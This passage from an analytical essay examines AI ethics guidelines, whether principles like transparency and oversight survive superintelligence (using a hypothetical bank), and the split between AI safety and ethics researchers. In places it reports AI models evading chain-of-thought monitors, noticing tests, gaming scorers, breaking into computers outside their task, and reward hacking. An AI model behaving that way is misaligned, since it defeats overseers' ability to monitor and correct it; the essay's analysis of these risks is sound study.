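In the same study, Gornet's team looked at the words that appear alongside AGI. In documents that mention it, technical vocabulary no longer forms a separate group, and the group of regulatory vocabulary shrinks. The remaining groups concern standards, moral questions and health. The team concludes that AGI is not of technical interest. This conclusion applies to ethics charters, since technical researchers who worked on AGI safety mostly published papers, which the study did not include. The team also says that people commonly connect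 the term AGI with a "moral panic", so it did not approach the subject neutrally.

### Why do most guidelines leave it out?

Hagendorff suggests that guidelines tend not to raise existential threats because of their writers' backgrounds. He thinks most guidelines came from people trained in computer science or its applications, and that philosophers and others in "speculative disciplines" would have been more likely to raise these threats.

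The history of the Asilomar principles gives this some support. CSER (2017) reports that all three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge gave talks or appeared on panels at the Asilomar conference. Researchers from Bostrom's institute in Oxford also attended. The other counterexamples fit less well. OpenAI is an AI laboratory, the IEEE is an association of engineers, and AI researchers were behind the Beijing principles. Technical training evidently did not stop these groups from thinking about AGI. Contact with people who already took AGI seriously may have mattered more than academic background.

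Hagendorff also connects the content of guidelines with the sex of their authors. Women were 41.7% of the named authors in his final sample, but only 31.3% without the four reports from AI Now, a deliberately women-led organisation. He argues that men tend to think about ethics in terms of rules and calculation, and that this explains why guidelines neglect care and social relationships. Even if he is right, this does not explain why guidelines omit superintelligence. He considers AI Now's reports the closest to an ethics of care, yet the title of the first explicitly limits its scope to AI technologies "in the near-term".

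A more promising explanation is that people who write guidelines prefer problems with technical remedies. Hagendorff points out that engineers have already developed tools for the issues that guidelines mention most, such as programs that detect bias or protect personal data. Corrêa and colleagues similarly suggest that transparency received attention because researchers had methods to offer, whereas they had few for truthfulness and labour rights. This would make superintelligence an unattractive topic, because nobody had a tested method for controlling it.

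This also fits some omissions unrelated to AGI. Only one of the 21 guidelines in Hagendorff's preprint discusses hidden costs, such as energy use and badly paid people who label data, and only two discuss protecting whistleblowers. However, the causation could run the other way, because if guidelines and public criticism demanded fairness, companies had a reason to pay for fairness tools. Also, 15 of the guidelines mention the common good, although no one has a technical fix for it.

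Many authors also doubted that AGI was a serious prospect. Hagendorff cites a law scholar for the view that "real" experts generally regard it as rather absurd, and notes that the best-known people to express fear of superintelligence, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, lacked technical experience in AI. This is hard to reconcile with his own remark in the published version that much of the AI community thought AGI likely. He supports that remark partly with a survey by Müller and Bostrom, published in 2016, in which experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from superintelligence at about one in three. Some of those experts were attending a conference on AGI, so they were not typical of the field. Opinion was probably divided, and a committee that needs unanimous agreement will often leave out what its members disagree about. The European group's footnote looks like the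 result of such a compromise.

Expert doubt has weakened considerably since then. If doubt was the main reason for the gap, newer guidelines should mention AGI more often. The existing counts are not enough to test this because they mostly cover older documents, and nearly two thirds of Corrêa's sample dates from 2017 to 2019. One important document has moved in the opposite direction. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), Sam Altman's new principles for OpenAI emphasize AGI less than the 2018 Charter did, and emphasize present problems and who holds power more.

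Another, simpler explanation, which these studies hardly consider, is that many organisations write guidelines for themselves. In the Jobin review, 24 of the 84 documents addressed the issuer's own members or employees. A Finnish bank that tells its staff how to use AI has little reason to discuss superintelligence, so we cannot infer from the omission whether the bank thought the risk was real. The omission is more surprising in documents meant to cover the ethics of AI as a whole, like those of UNESCO.

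### Do guidelines change what people do?

Hagendorff asks whether guidelines influence decisions about AI, and answers "No, most often not". His main reason is weak enforcement, since an organisation that ignores its principles risks little more than some of its reputation or its membership of a professional body. Like critics of ethics washing, he also thinks companies use guidelines to fend off new laws. He did not measure any of this, and he says that very little had been written about how organisations put ethical goals into practice.

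The best direct test is a 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, such as whether to report a problem or how to handle users' data. Only some participants first saw the code of ethics of the ACM, the largest association of computing professionals. There was no significant difference between the two groups' answers, for students or for professionals.

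This is good evidence that showing people a code does little by itself, but guidelines may still be useful. The participants answered hypothetical questions and faced no penalty for ignoring the code, whereas an employer could build the same rules into its reviews and promotions. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects, and the code was for computing in general, not for AI.

For a later study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers described a gap between their employers' policies and practices. Product launches took priority, managers rewarded what they could measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. People who raised ethical problems often put their careers at some risk. The interviews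 cannot show how common these problems are, but they suggest why sincere principles might change very little.

Most guidelines also give little to act on. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools in only 2% of their documents, and 98% relied on non-binding rules. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed anything legally binding. The main problem is a lack of practical detail rather than length. Only two of the guidelines in Hagendorff's sample contain any real technical explanation, yet Gornet and colleagues found that about a fifth of their documents exceed 10,000 words. The 2019 edition of the IEEE guidelines has more than 108,000, compared with 75 for Microsoft's principles.

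In *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines*, Franzke (2022) adds that the 70 guidelines she studied do not adequately define "ethics". An employee who wanted to comply with them might therefore not know how.

Organisations can also change their principles when these become inconvenient. In 2018 Google listed applications of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025. The list may have restrained Google until then, and removing it drew criticism, but Google was still free to do so.

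Guidelines may have more influence through lawmakers than through the engineers who read them. Corrêa and colleagues cite the argument that principles are a useful starting point for discussions about regulation, and they observe that binding rules were becoming more common. A California resolution introduced in 2023 recites all 23 Asilomar principles, including the one on superintelligence, according to the text on LegiScan, a website that tracks American bills. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and places no obligation on developers.

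## Do principles written for present systems carry over to superintelligence?

Guidelines often call for transparency, human oversight, accountability, fairness and avoidance of harm, and organisations have ordinary methods for meeting each one. The principles could outlast any change in technology, since people could value fairness just as much in a world with superintelligence. The methods are less certain to last, and how well they work depends on the form a superintelligence takes.

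### An illustration: a bank and its lending system

A hypothetical bank receives 2,000 loan applications every working day. A program scores each application and lists its main reasons, and 40 loan officers make the final decisions. Each officer handles 50 cases in an eight-hour day, or just under ten minutes per case. Refused applicants learn the reasons and can appeal. Every three months the bank compares approval rates between groups of applicants, and a named manager answers for the results. If the program turns out to be faulty, the bank can withdraw it and offer loans to the people it wrongly refused.

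Suppose the bank replaces the program with each form of superintelligence in turn. The speed version judges applications as a good loan officer would, but 10,000 times as fast, so it could decide 500,000 a day. The collective version uses a huge number of agents to check documents, value houses, set interest rates and raise money, and other banks use copies of the same agents. The quality version works at an officer's pace but finds patterns in people's finances that no officer could follow. A real superintelligence could do far more than lend money, but a narrow job makes it easier to see which safeguards fail.

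### Transparency

The officers can compare the program's reasons with the applicant's file. Similarly, developers of language models can read the reasoning that a model writes before answering (its "chain of thought").

A speed superintelligence could give reasons that people understand, but too many for them to check. At the present pace, the bank would need 10,000 officers to check 500,000 decisions a day. Its 40 officers could check 2,000, or 0.4%. The bank could still estimate the error rate if those 2,000 were chosen at random. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the officers would find about 20 errors and could conclude that the true rate was probably between 0.6% and 1.4%. But about 5,000 applicants would have received a wrong decision that day, and the bank would have identified only about 20 of them.

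In a collective, every agent might explain its own part truthfully without the applicant learning why the application was refused. Suppose one agent values the house slightly lower than last month, another reports that borrowing has become more expensive, and a third adds a small margin for risk. Together these changes put the application below the approval threshold, although no single agent decided to refuse it.

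A quality superintelligence would have to simplify its reasons for the officers, and they couldn't tell whether the simplified reasons matched the real ones. Developers already have a milder form of this problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and it sometimes succeeded.

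OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra could be both better aligned and harder to monitor, but being harder to monitor might by itself reduce the number of flags, which makes the improvement less reassuring.

The trend seems likely to continue. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control what they do write, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They admit that these are imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's finding that a newer version of Astra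 was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Some of this depends on companies' choices. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of a network repeatedly. They feared that rivals would take the design further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that examine a network's internal activity. That might help with a system whose explanations are unreliable, but the officers would still need someone to translate what the monitors found.

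### Human oversight

Officers who can overrule a program provide real oversight only if they check what it has done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how such checking changed at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them.

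By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes. Because the total number of changes had also grown, roughly nine times as many had no human review.

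Yet the company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or perhaps the harm doesn't show up in reversals, as with code that will be difficult to maintain. This was a single, unusually enthusiastic company, but it took only a threefold increase in work to produce this shift, and a speed superintelligence could increase the work far more.

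Evidence on groups of agents supports the same conclusion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of it. For developers who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of these developers' changes in early 2024, before such agents were available, so the fleets can't explain the entire gap.

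Reviewers also depend on AI to understand what they are reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers who used AI for review did so for this purpose. This is a sensible way to save time, but it makes the human check less independent.

At present, people also stay involved because the work would fail without them. Fortune (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. As systems improve, this reason will disappear, and organisations will have to pay for supervision only for safety.

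The bank could keep its officers in charge of a speed superintelligence by making it wait for their signatures. The system would finish the day's 2,000 applications in about two minutes, and the officers would take the rest of the day to approve them, as they do now. The bank would gain little, and a rival that didn't require signatures could answer its customers in seconds. The threat to oversight comes mostly from competition, and a law requiring signatures at every bank could remove it.

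An automatic stop is another possibility. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The bank might set its system to stop whenever refusals rose to twice their usual level. This would be fast enough, but it would catch only the problems that somebody had thought to measure. With a collective, the automatic stop would also have to halt every agent that could continue the work, including those at other banks.

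Quality superintelligence poses a harder problem, because the officers would usually be wrong to overrule it. If they changed 100 decisions and 90 of the changes made things worse, the bank would have good reason to tell them to stop. They could still decide how much the system may lend, what information it may use and when to switch it off. They could do this without judging each loan better than the system does, but the system would have to accept the limits, and a good lending record would not establish that it does.

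### Persuasion and consent

The bank's system would talk to people as well as score them. Applicants must decide whether to accept a loan, and officers whether to accept a recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that either group would decide freely. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

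In the first experiment, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

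The advantage seems to have come from speed and length. AI wrote 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach 43 of them, and in another condition limited the AI to human length and pace. Under those limits, AI only tied with the coached debaters. The limits changed both pace and length, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In this task, at least, AI resembled a speed superintelligence more than a quality one.

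Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. Banks commonly treat a customer who has received all the relevant information as having given informed consent. In these experiments, though, giving people more information mostly increased the persuader's influence.

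In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. But someone persuaded to sign a 25-year mortgage at the end of the conversation would still be bound by it after the effect faded.

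The participants were online survey takers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, so a bank's customers might be more cautious. The bank could also limit the length and pace of the system's messages. That would help against a speed superintelligence, but not against a quality superintelligence that could find the one argument a particular person would accept. With a collective superintelligence, an applicant who sought a second opinion elsewhere might get it from a copy of the same agent.

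### Accountability

A named manager can answer for the bank's decisions if the manager has the power to prevent mistakes, can find out about them, and has something to lose. Speed mainly affects what the manager can find out. If the system revised its lending policy every subjective week, that would be about once a minute of real time. It could keep perfect records of which policy had applied to which applicant, but the manager would only have time to click a button approving each revision.

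Something like this had already happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Similarly, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written changes received no review and people often steered the agents instead of checking their code independently. The records may still show a person's name beside each decision, but an auditor can learn less from that name than before.

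With a collective, investigators might find no agent or employee who was at fault. Under strict liability, which predates AI, a court can still make the bank pay for the harm without establishing who caused it or whether anyone was careless. Nobody needs to understand the system, so strict liability could apply equally well to all three forms. It would also give the bank a reason to investigate problems itself.

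However, strict liability works only while the bank can pay and the courts can make it pay. A court could order the bank to compensate a thousand wrongly refused applicants, but it could not repair a collapse of the financial system. It could also do little to enforce its orders if the superintelligence controlled the money.

Quality superintelligence also makes blame hard to assign fairly. A manager who knows that the system's advice has always been better than their own judgement acts reasonably in following it, even if the result is terrible. Ignoring it would be less reasonable. We might have to hold people responsible for deciding to install the system, because they could not properly judge its later decisions.

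### Fairness

Speed would make some unfairness detectable sooner. Suppose the bank's applicants fall into two groups of equal size and about half of them receive a loan. At 2,000 decisions a day, the bank would need roughly 20 working days of data to distinguish a real gap of one percentage point between the groups' approval rates from chance. The speed version would make the same 40,000 decisions in about 40 minutes. It would still decide on just as many applicants before the gap became visible, so earlier detection would benefit applicants only if somebody acted on the result within the hour.

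A collective could make unfairness harder to escape. Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one such person in 100,000. If the banks use copies of the same agents and make the same mistakes, all five will refuse one in ten. Each bank could check its own approval rates and find nothing worse than before, so somebody would have to examine the banks together to find the problem.

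More intelligence can show the effects of each policy, but the hardest question, which policy is fair, would remain even with a perfect system. Suppose that 80% of applicants in one group would repay a loan but only 60% in another, perhaps because employers have long paid the second group less. A quality superintelligence that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second without misjudging anyone. To make the approval rates equal, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not.

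Governments also change their positions on this. According to the National Consumer Law Center, American credit regulations had included a reference to an "effects test" since 1977, under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules, removed the reference in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) explains that the bureau will no longer use statistical analyses of this kind to identify discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

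The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026 and that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. In principle, a lending system could break the bureau's rules in June and comply with them in August while making the same decisions.

### Avoidance of harm

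The bank can test a new program on last year's applications, then use it for a few customers, watch the results and go back to the old program if necessary. This works only if the results arrive in time, and a faster system would not make borrowers default any sooner. If the first defaults took six months to appear, the present bank would have decided about 250,000 applications by then, while the speed version could have decided more than 60 million. The bank could avoid this by expanding the program's use slowly, but it would again lose most of the benefit.

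Testing agents separately would miss some of the harms they cause collectively. Suppose thousands of lending agents noticed a factory closing and all stopped lending in the same town on the same afternoon. House prices would fall because nobody could get a mortgage, and the fall would seem to justify the refusals. Each agent would have made a defensible decision and passed its tests.

A quality superintelligence might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Current models show signs of noticing when people are evaluating them, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that notices a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it, but the bank would still learn less than it wanted to, because it needs to know how the system behaves when it doesn't think anyone is watching.

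Some developers already treat harms that cannot be corrected as a separate category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the dangerous abilities that the company tracks most closely, including that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI deals with persuasion outside this framework, for example by restricting political campaigning with its products. That is reasonable if persuasion does gradual harm that people can notice and reverse, but less reasonable if a system can persuade the people who would need to notice the harm.

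### The bank under all three forms

| Principle | How the bank meets it today | Speed | Collective | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Officers read the reasons for each decision | They can read only a sample | Each agent explains only its own part | They cannot verify the explanation |
| Human oversight | Officers can overrule the program | Works if the system waits for them | They must be able to stop every agent | Overruling usually makes decisions worse |
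| Accountability | A named manager answers for results | The manager finds out too late | Nobody may be at fault, but the bank can still pay | The manager cannot judge the advice |
| Fairness | The bank compares approval rates | Gaps show up sooner | Several banks may share one mistake | Better prediction does not settle what is fair |
| Avoidance of harm | The bank tests, expands slowly and can go back | Decisions outrun their results | Agents that are safe alone may do harm together | The system may recognise a test |

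The bank could solve most of the problems in the speed column if it were willing to slow the system down. It could solve many of those in the collective column by cooperating with other banks and regulators. Neither step would do much about the problems in the quality column. For those, people would need either better tools for understanding the system or strong independent grounds for trusting it.

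### The case for continuity

Some researchers think that superintelligence would present familiar problems on a larger scale. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, was an influential early statement of this view. It used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of accident. For example, a robot whose reward depended on not seeing any mess might switch off its camera. The fault lies in the objective, so a system can have it at any level of intelligence.

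Later systems have behaved similarly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, tried to fool their scorer. The bank would have the same problem if it rewarded its system for avoiding defaults, since the easiest way to have no defaults is to make no loans. Its officers would quickly notice that, but a superintelligence with the same faulty instruction could find subtler solutions, such as secretly lending people the money for their repayments or persuading a government to redefine "default".

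In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) also see a familiar problem from requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out what people want from a software system and writing it down precisely. They compare a superintelligence with a badly specified goal to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Writing the goal in formal logic would remove some ambiguity, but someone would still have to connect its symbols to real things, such as paperclips. They also know of no general way to make sure that a specification leaves nothing out.

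*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) describes an "organic continuum" between present and long-term safety problems. In its example, a medical system recommends an unusual treatment for reasons that doctors cannot follow. The doctors then face a situation that would never have arisen with a human diagnosis, and the patient may suffer as a result. Research on making such a system intelligible is useful now and might also help with a much more capable one.

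These arguments show that the faults are similar, but not that the remedies will work equally well. The same engine failure is more dangerous in an aeroplane than in a car, because the pilot can't pull over and stop. Most present remedies also depend on people noticing the fault, so they could fail even against ordinary faults if systems become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that some principles can carry over better than others within a single system. Pachocki observes that the agents respected a rule against manipulating people, yet broke into computers outside their task. Their training had covered the first boundary well enough but not the second. He says developers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will generalize to new situations, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI.

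### The case for discontinuity

People who write guidelines generally assume that someone can notice an error, appeal against it and repair it. If a bank's program wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the applicant can complain and get the loan, perhaps with some compensation, and the bank can correct the program. If a superintelligence had escaped human control, nobody would be able to act on a complaint, and people might not get a second chance to build the system correctly.

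This would require systems to be much more reliable. The bank can accept mistakes in 1% of its decisions because it can correct 20 a day. Suppose that each new superintelligent system carried an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. After 50 such systems, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, so a failure rate that is good for a lender would be far too high for these systems.

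Existing safety engineering might not help much either. Kaindl and Ferdigg point out that it concentrates on hazards in a system's surroundings and on functions that fail. A superintelligence could pursue the wrong goal with every part working perfectly. They expect present methods to be adequate for specifying physical or informational limits on a superintelligence. They are much less confident about specifying its motives, because existing theory covers the goals of the people who commission a system but not goals the system might set for itself while running.

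But the contrast with present systems is less sharp than that, because people can't see or repair every error now either. When the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, it never learns of its mistake. It could find such mistakes only by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. Some present harms are also permanent, as when a family loses its home because it couldn't refinance a loan in time.

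A first failure may also be recoverable. OpenAI contained the Hugging Face attack and then changed some of its plans. If abilities grow gradually, developers may get many such warnings before anyone builds a superintelligence. The warnings would be less useful if the most dangerous behaviour did not appear in weaker systems, as in a treacherous turn.

The argument also has no threshold for when repair stops being possible. Someone who claims that experience with weaker systems counts for nothing has no evidence for any safety method, including their own. They could consistently conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, but that is a much stronger claim than saying that guidelines for loan programs are inadequate. I would put more weight on a more modest version of the argument, that developers should rely less on learning from mistakes as mistakes become harder to undo.

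### Whose values?

Solving the technical part of alignment would let developers give a system the values they wanted, but they would still have to choose those values. At a bank, for example, shareholders want profit, depositors want safe investments, applicants want loans, and a regulator may want equal treatment or equal results. A system perfectly aligned with the shareholders might still treat applicants badly.

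Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do what someone asks) from value alignment (whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict). He thinks a well-aligned AI should act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity". These are good aims, but people who share them could still disagree about whether the bank should equalise approval rates.

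Sarma and colleagues favour having machines learn human values from people, and they think neuroscience and psychology could give the machines a more accurate starting point. But they caution that other scientists have been unable to reproduce many published findings in such fields. People's behaviour also does not show which of their habits they would defend. A system that learned from a bank's past decisions might learn that the bank's officers valued reliability and also that they distrusted people from a certain neighbourhood. It would need some further standard to keep the preference for reliability and discard the distrust.

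Kaindl and Ferdigg suggest consulting the major stakeholders, perhaps partly through web questionnaires, and they think the larger task is to find out what humanity wants from AI. This consultation would help, but someone would have to decide who counts as a stakeholder and what to do when the answers conflict. People without internet access would have no say in a web questionnaire, and a simple majority might vote to treat a minority badly.

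Ethicists and political philosophers have worked on these questions for much longer than AI researchers have. John Rawls, for example, proposed that people choose the rules of their society as if they didn't know what position they would occupy. Someone who might turn out to be either a shareholder or a refused applicant has a reason to consider the interests of both. Rawls's critics dispute his method and the rules he derived from it, so engineers can't take a finished set of values from ethics and install it. But they can use the field's arguments for and against particular choices, and its experience of how institutions can make decisions that the losing side will accept.

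Those institutions in turn depend on a solution to the problem that AI safety researchers study. A committee's fair lending policy, or a court's order to change a bank's lending system, would achieve nothing if the bank could not make the system comply. People also need to be able to change their decisions later, as the American regulator did in 2026, whether or not the change was right. Pachocki wants future AI systems to keep human values even when they believe that nobody is supervising them. If such a system also refused all later correction, people would be permanently bound by its developers' understanding of human values.

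## Why did AI safety and AI ethics become separate communities, and does one distract from the other?

An AI system needs good values and a reliable way of keeping to them, but mostly different people work on these two problems. AI ethicists and AI safety researchers come from different disciplines, publish at different conferences and depend on different funders. Since at least 2016 they have also argued in public about whether talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Surveys of the public provide little evidence that it does, but nobody has properly tested whether it affects budgets and laws, where distraction would matter most.

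### Different founders, disciplines and funders

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, begins with pioneers such as Good and Marvin Minsky, who expected machines to reach human-level thinking soon. When those predictions failed, AI entered a quieter period, the "AI winter", and most researchers turned to narrow programs for particular tasks. Many of them avoided the subject of human-level AI from then on because they feared losing what the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called "our respectability".

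AI safety grew up largely outside this mainstream. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and say it was heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to that movement, funded safety research. According to Baum, the moral reasoning is that if all lives matter equally, future lives matter too, and they could far outnumber those of people alive today. Someone who accepts this may see a racially biased sentencing program as minor compared with a threat to everyone who will ever live. Baum observes that people who object to the bias start from the same belief in equality.

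According to Roytburg and Miller, AI ethics draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers have their own conferences, such as FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), and large American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have funded its organisations. One of these organisations is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google in 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. TIME describes two main lines of work at DAIR, one on the technology industry's dependence on badly paid workers and the other on the ideological roots of the people trying to build AGI.

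These backgrounds lead people to diagnose the same failure differently. If a bank's lending system refused too many applicants from one district, a safety researcher would probably ask whether the system was pursuing the goal the bank gave it. An ethicist would be more likely to ask why the system was designed to serve the bank's goal and not the applicants' interests.

### "Presentists" against "futurists"

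The disagreement came into the open around 2016 because deep learning had made AI far more useful and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, with help from a few celebrities, had made AI's distant future a respectable topic. Baum calls those who wanted to focus attention on current and near-term AI "presentists", and those who preferred to focus it on radically transformative future AI "futurists".

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that worrying about superintelligence was a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into their systems. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared such worries to fears of overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that it might.

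The presentists were a mixed group, though, and not all of them were ethicists. Crawford complained about injustice, while Ng argued that nobody could say anything useful about so uncertain a future. Baum notes that many AI researchers preferred near-term work for its scientific merit and thought its social effects were someone else's job. Some presentists therefore had little interest in discrimination, and people with quite different priorities have called long-term concerns a distraction ever since.

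### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training of more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and more than 33,000 people eventually signed. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading AI scientists and the heads of the companies building the most capable systems.

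The replies were sharp. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent AI ethicist, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that corporate laboratories were using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later took the milder position that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

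The argument continued in 2025 and 2026. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attacked that year's predictions of doom, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. There were also attempts to reconcile the two communities, including a new conference on "safe and ethical AI" where Roytburg and Miller presented their paper. They welcomed the conference but noticed that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

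### 6,442 papers

Roytburg and Miller's study is the first large attempt to measure the separation. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on safety, security or ethics. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "human dignity". They found 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to remove those that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

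They scored each paper by dividing its safety keyword matches by all its keyword matches, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. Papers that scored 1 counted as safety papers, those that scored 0 counted as ethics papers, and the rest were mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored authors from their papers in the same way, kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

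In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and 68.2% of those involving an ethicist were with another ethicist. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of five or fewer co-authorships linked only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethicist, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the camps, so Roytburg and Miller concluded that the connection between the fields was fragile.

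The three collaboration figures imply that of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethicists and 169 join one of each. If the same people had chosen their co-authors at random, only about half of the links would have stayed within a camp, so the actual share of 83.1% looks like a large departure from chance.

### How well does the co-authorship study hold up?

In the network, 51% of authors belong to neither camp, because their papers match keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But under their definitions, an exclusive safety author and an exclusive ethicist could never have written a paper together, because the paper would match at least one keyword and so make one of them mixed. All the links between the camps must therefore involve mixed authors.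 The three percentages fit together exactly if Roytburg and Miller sorted every mixed author into one camp or the other, which they probably did. Someone with nine papers on tricking chatbots and eight on bias could then count as a safety researcher.

The 51% figure may overstate how many people work in both fields, since one stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed. But only 9.5% of papers are mixed, so many of these authors must have written some papers that count as safety and others that count as ethics.

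A more serious problem is that the same papers determine both the researchers' labels and the links between them. Suppose nobody cares about camps, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author writes three papers with different people. If two authors share a safety paper, each has a 75% chance of having at least one more among their other two, which is enough to count as a safety researcher. They will end up in the same camp 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), rather than the 50% we would expect from people with no preference. Shuffling the labels does not remove this bias. A fairer test would label both authors using only the papers they did not write together.

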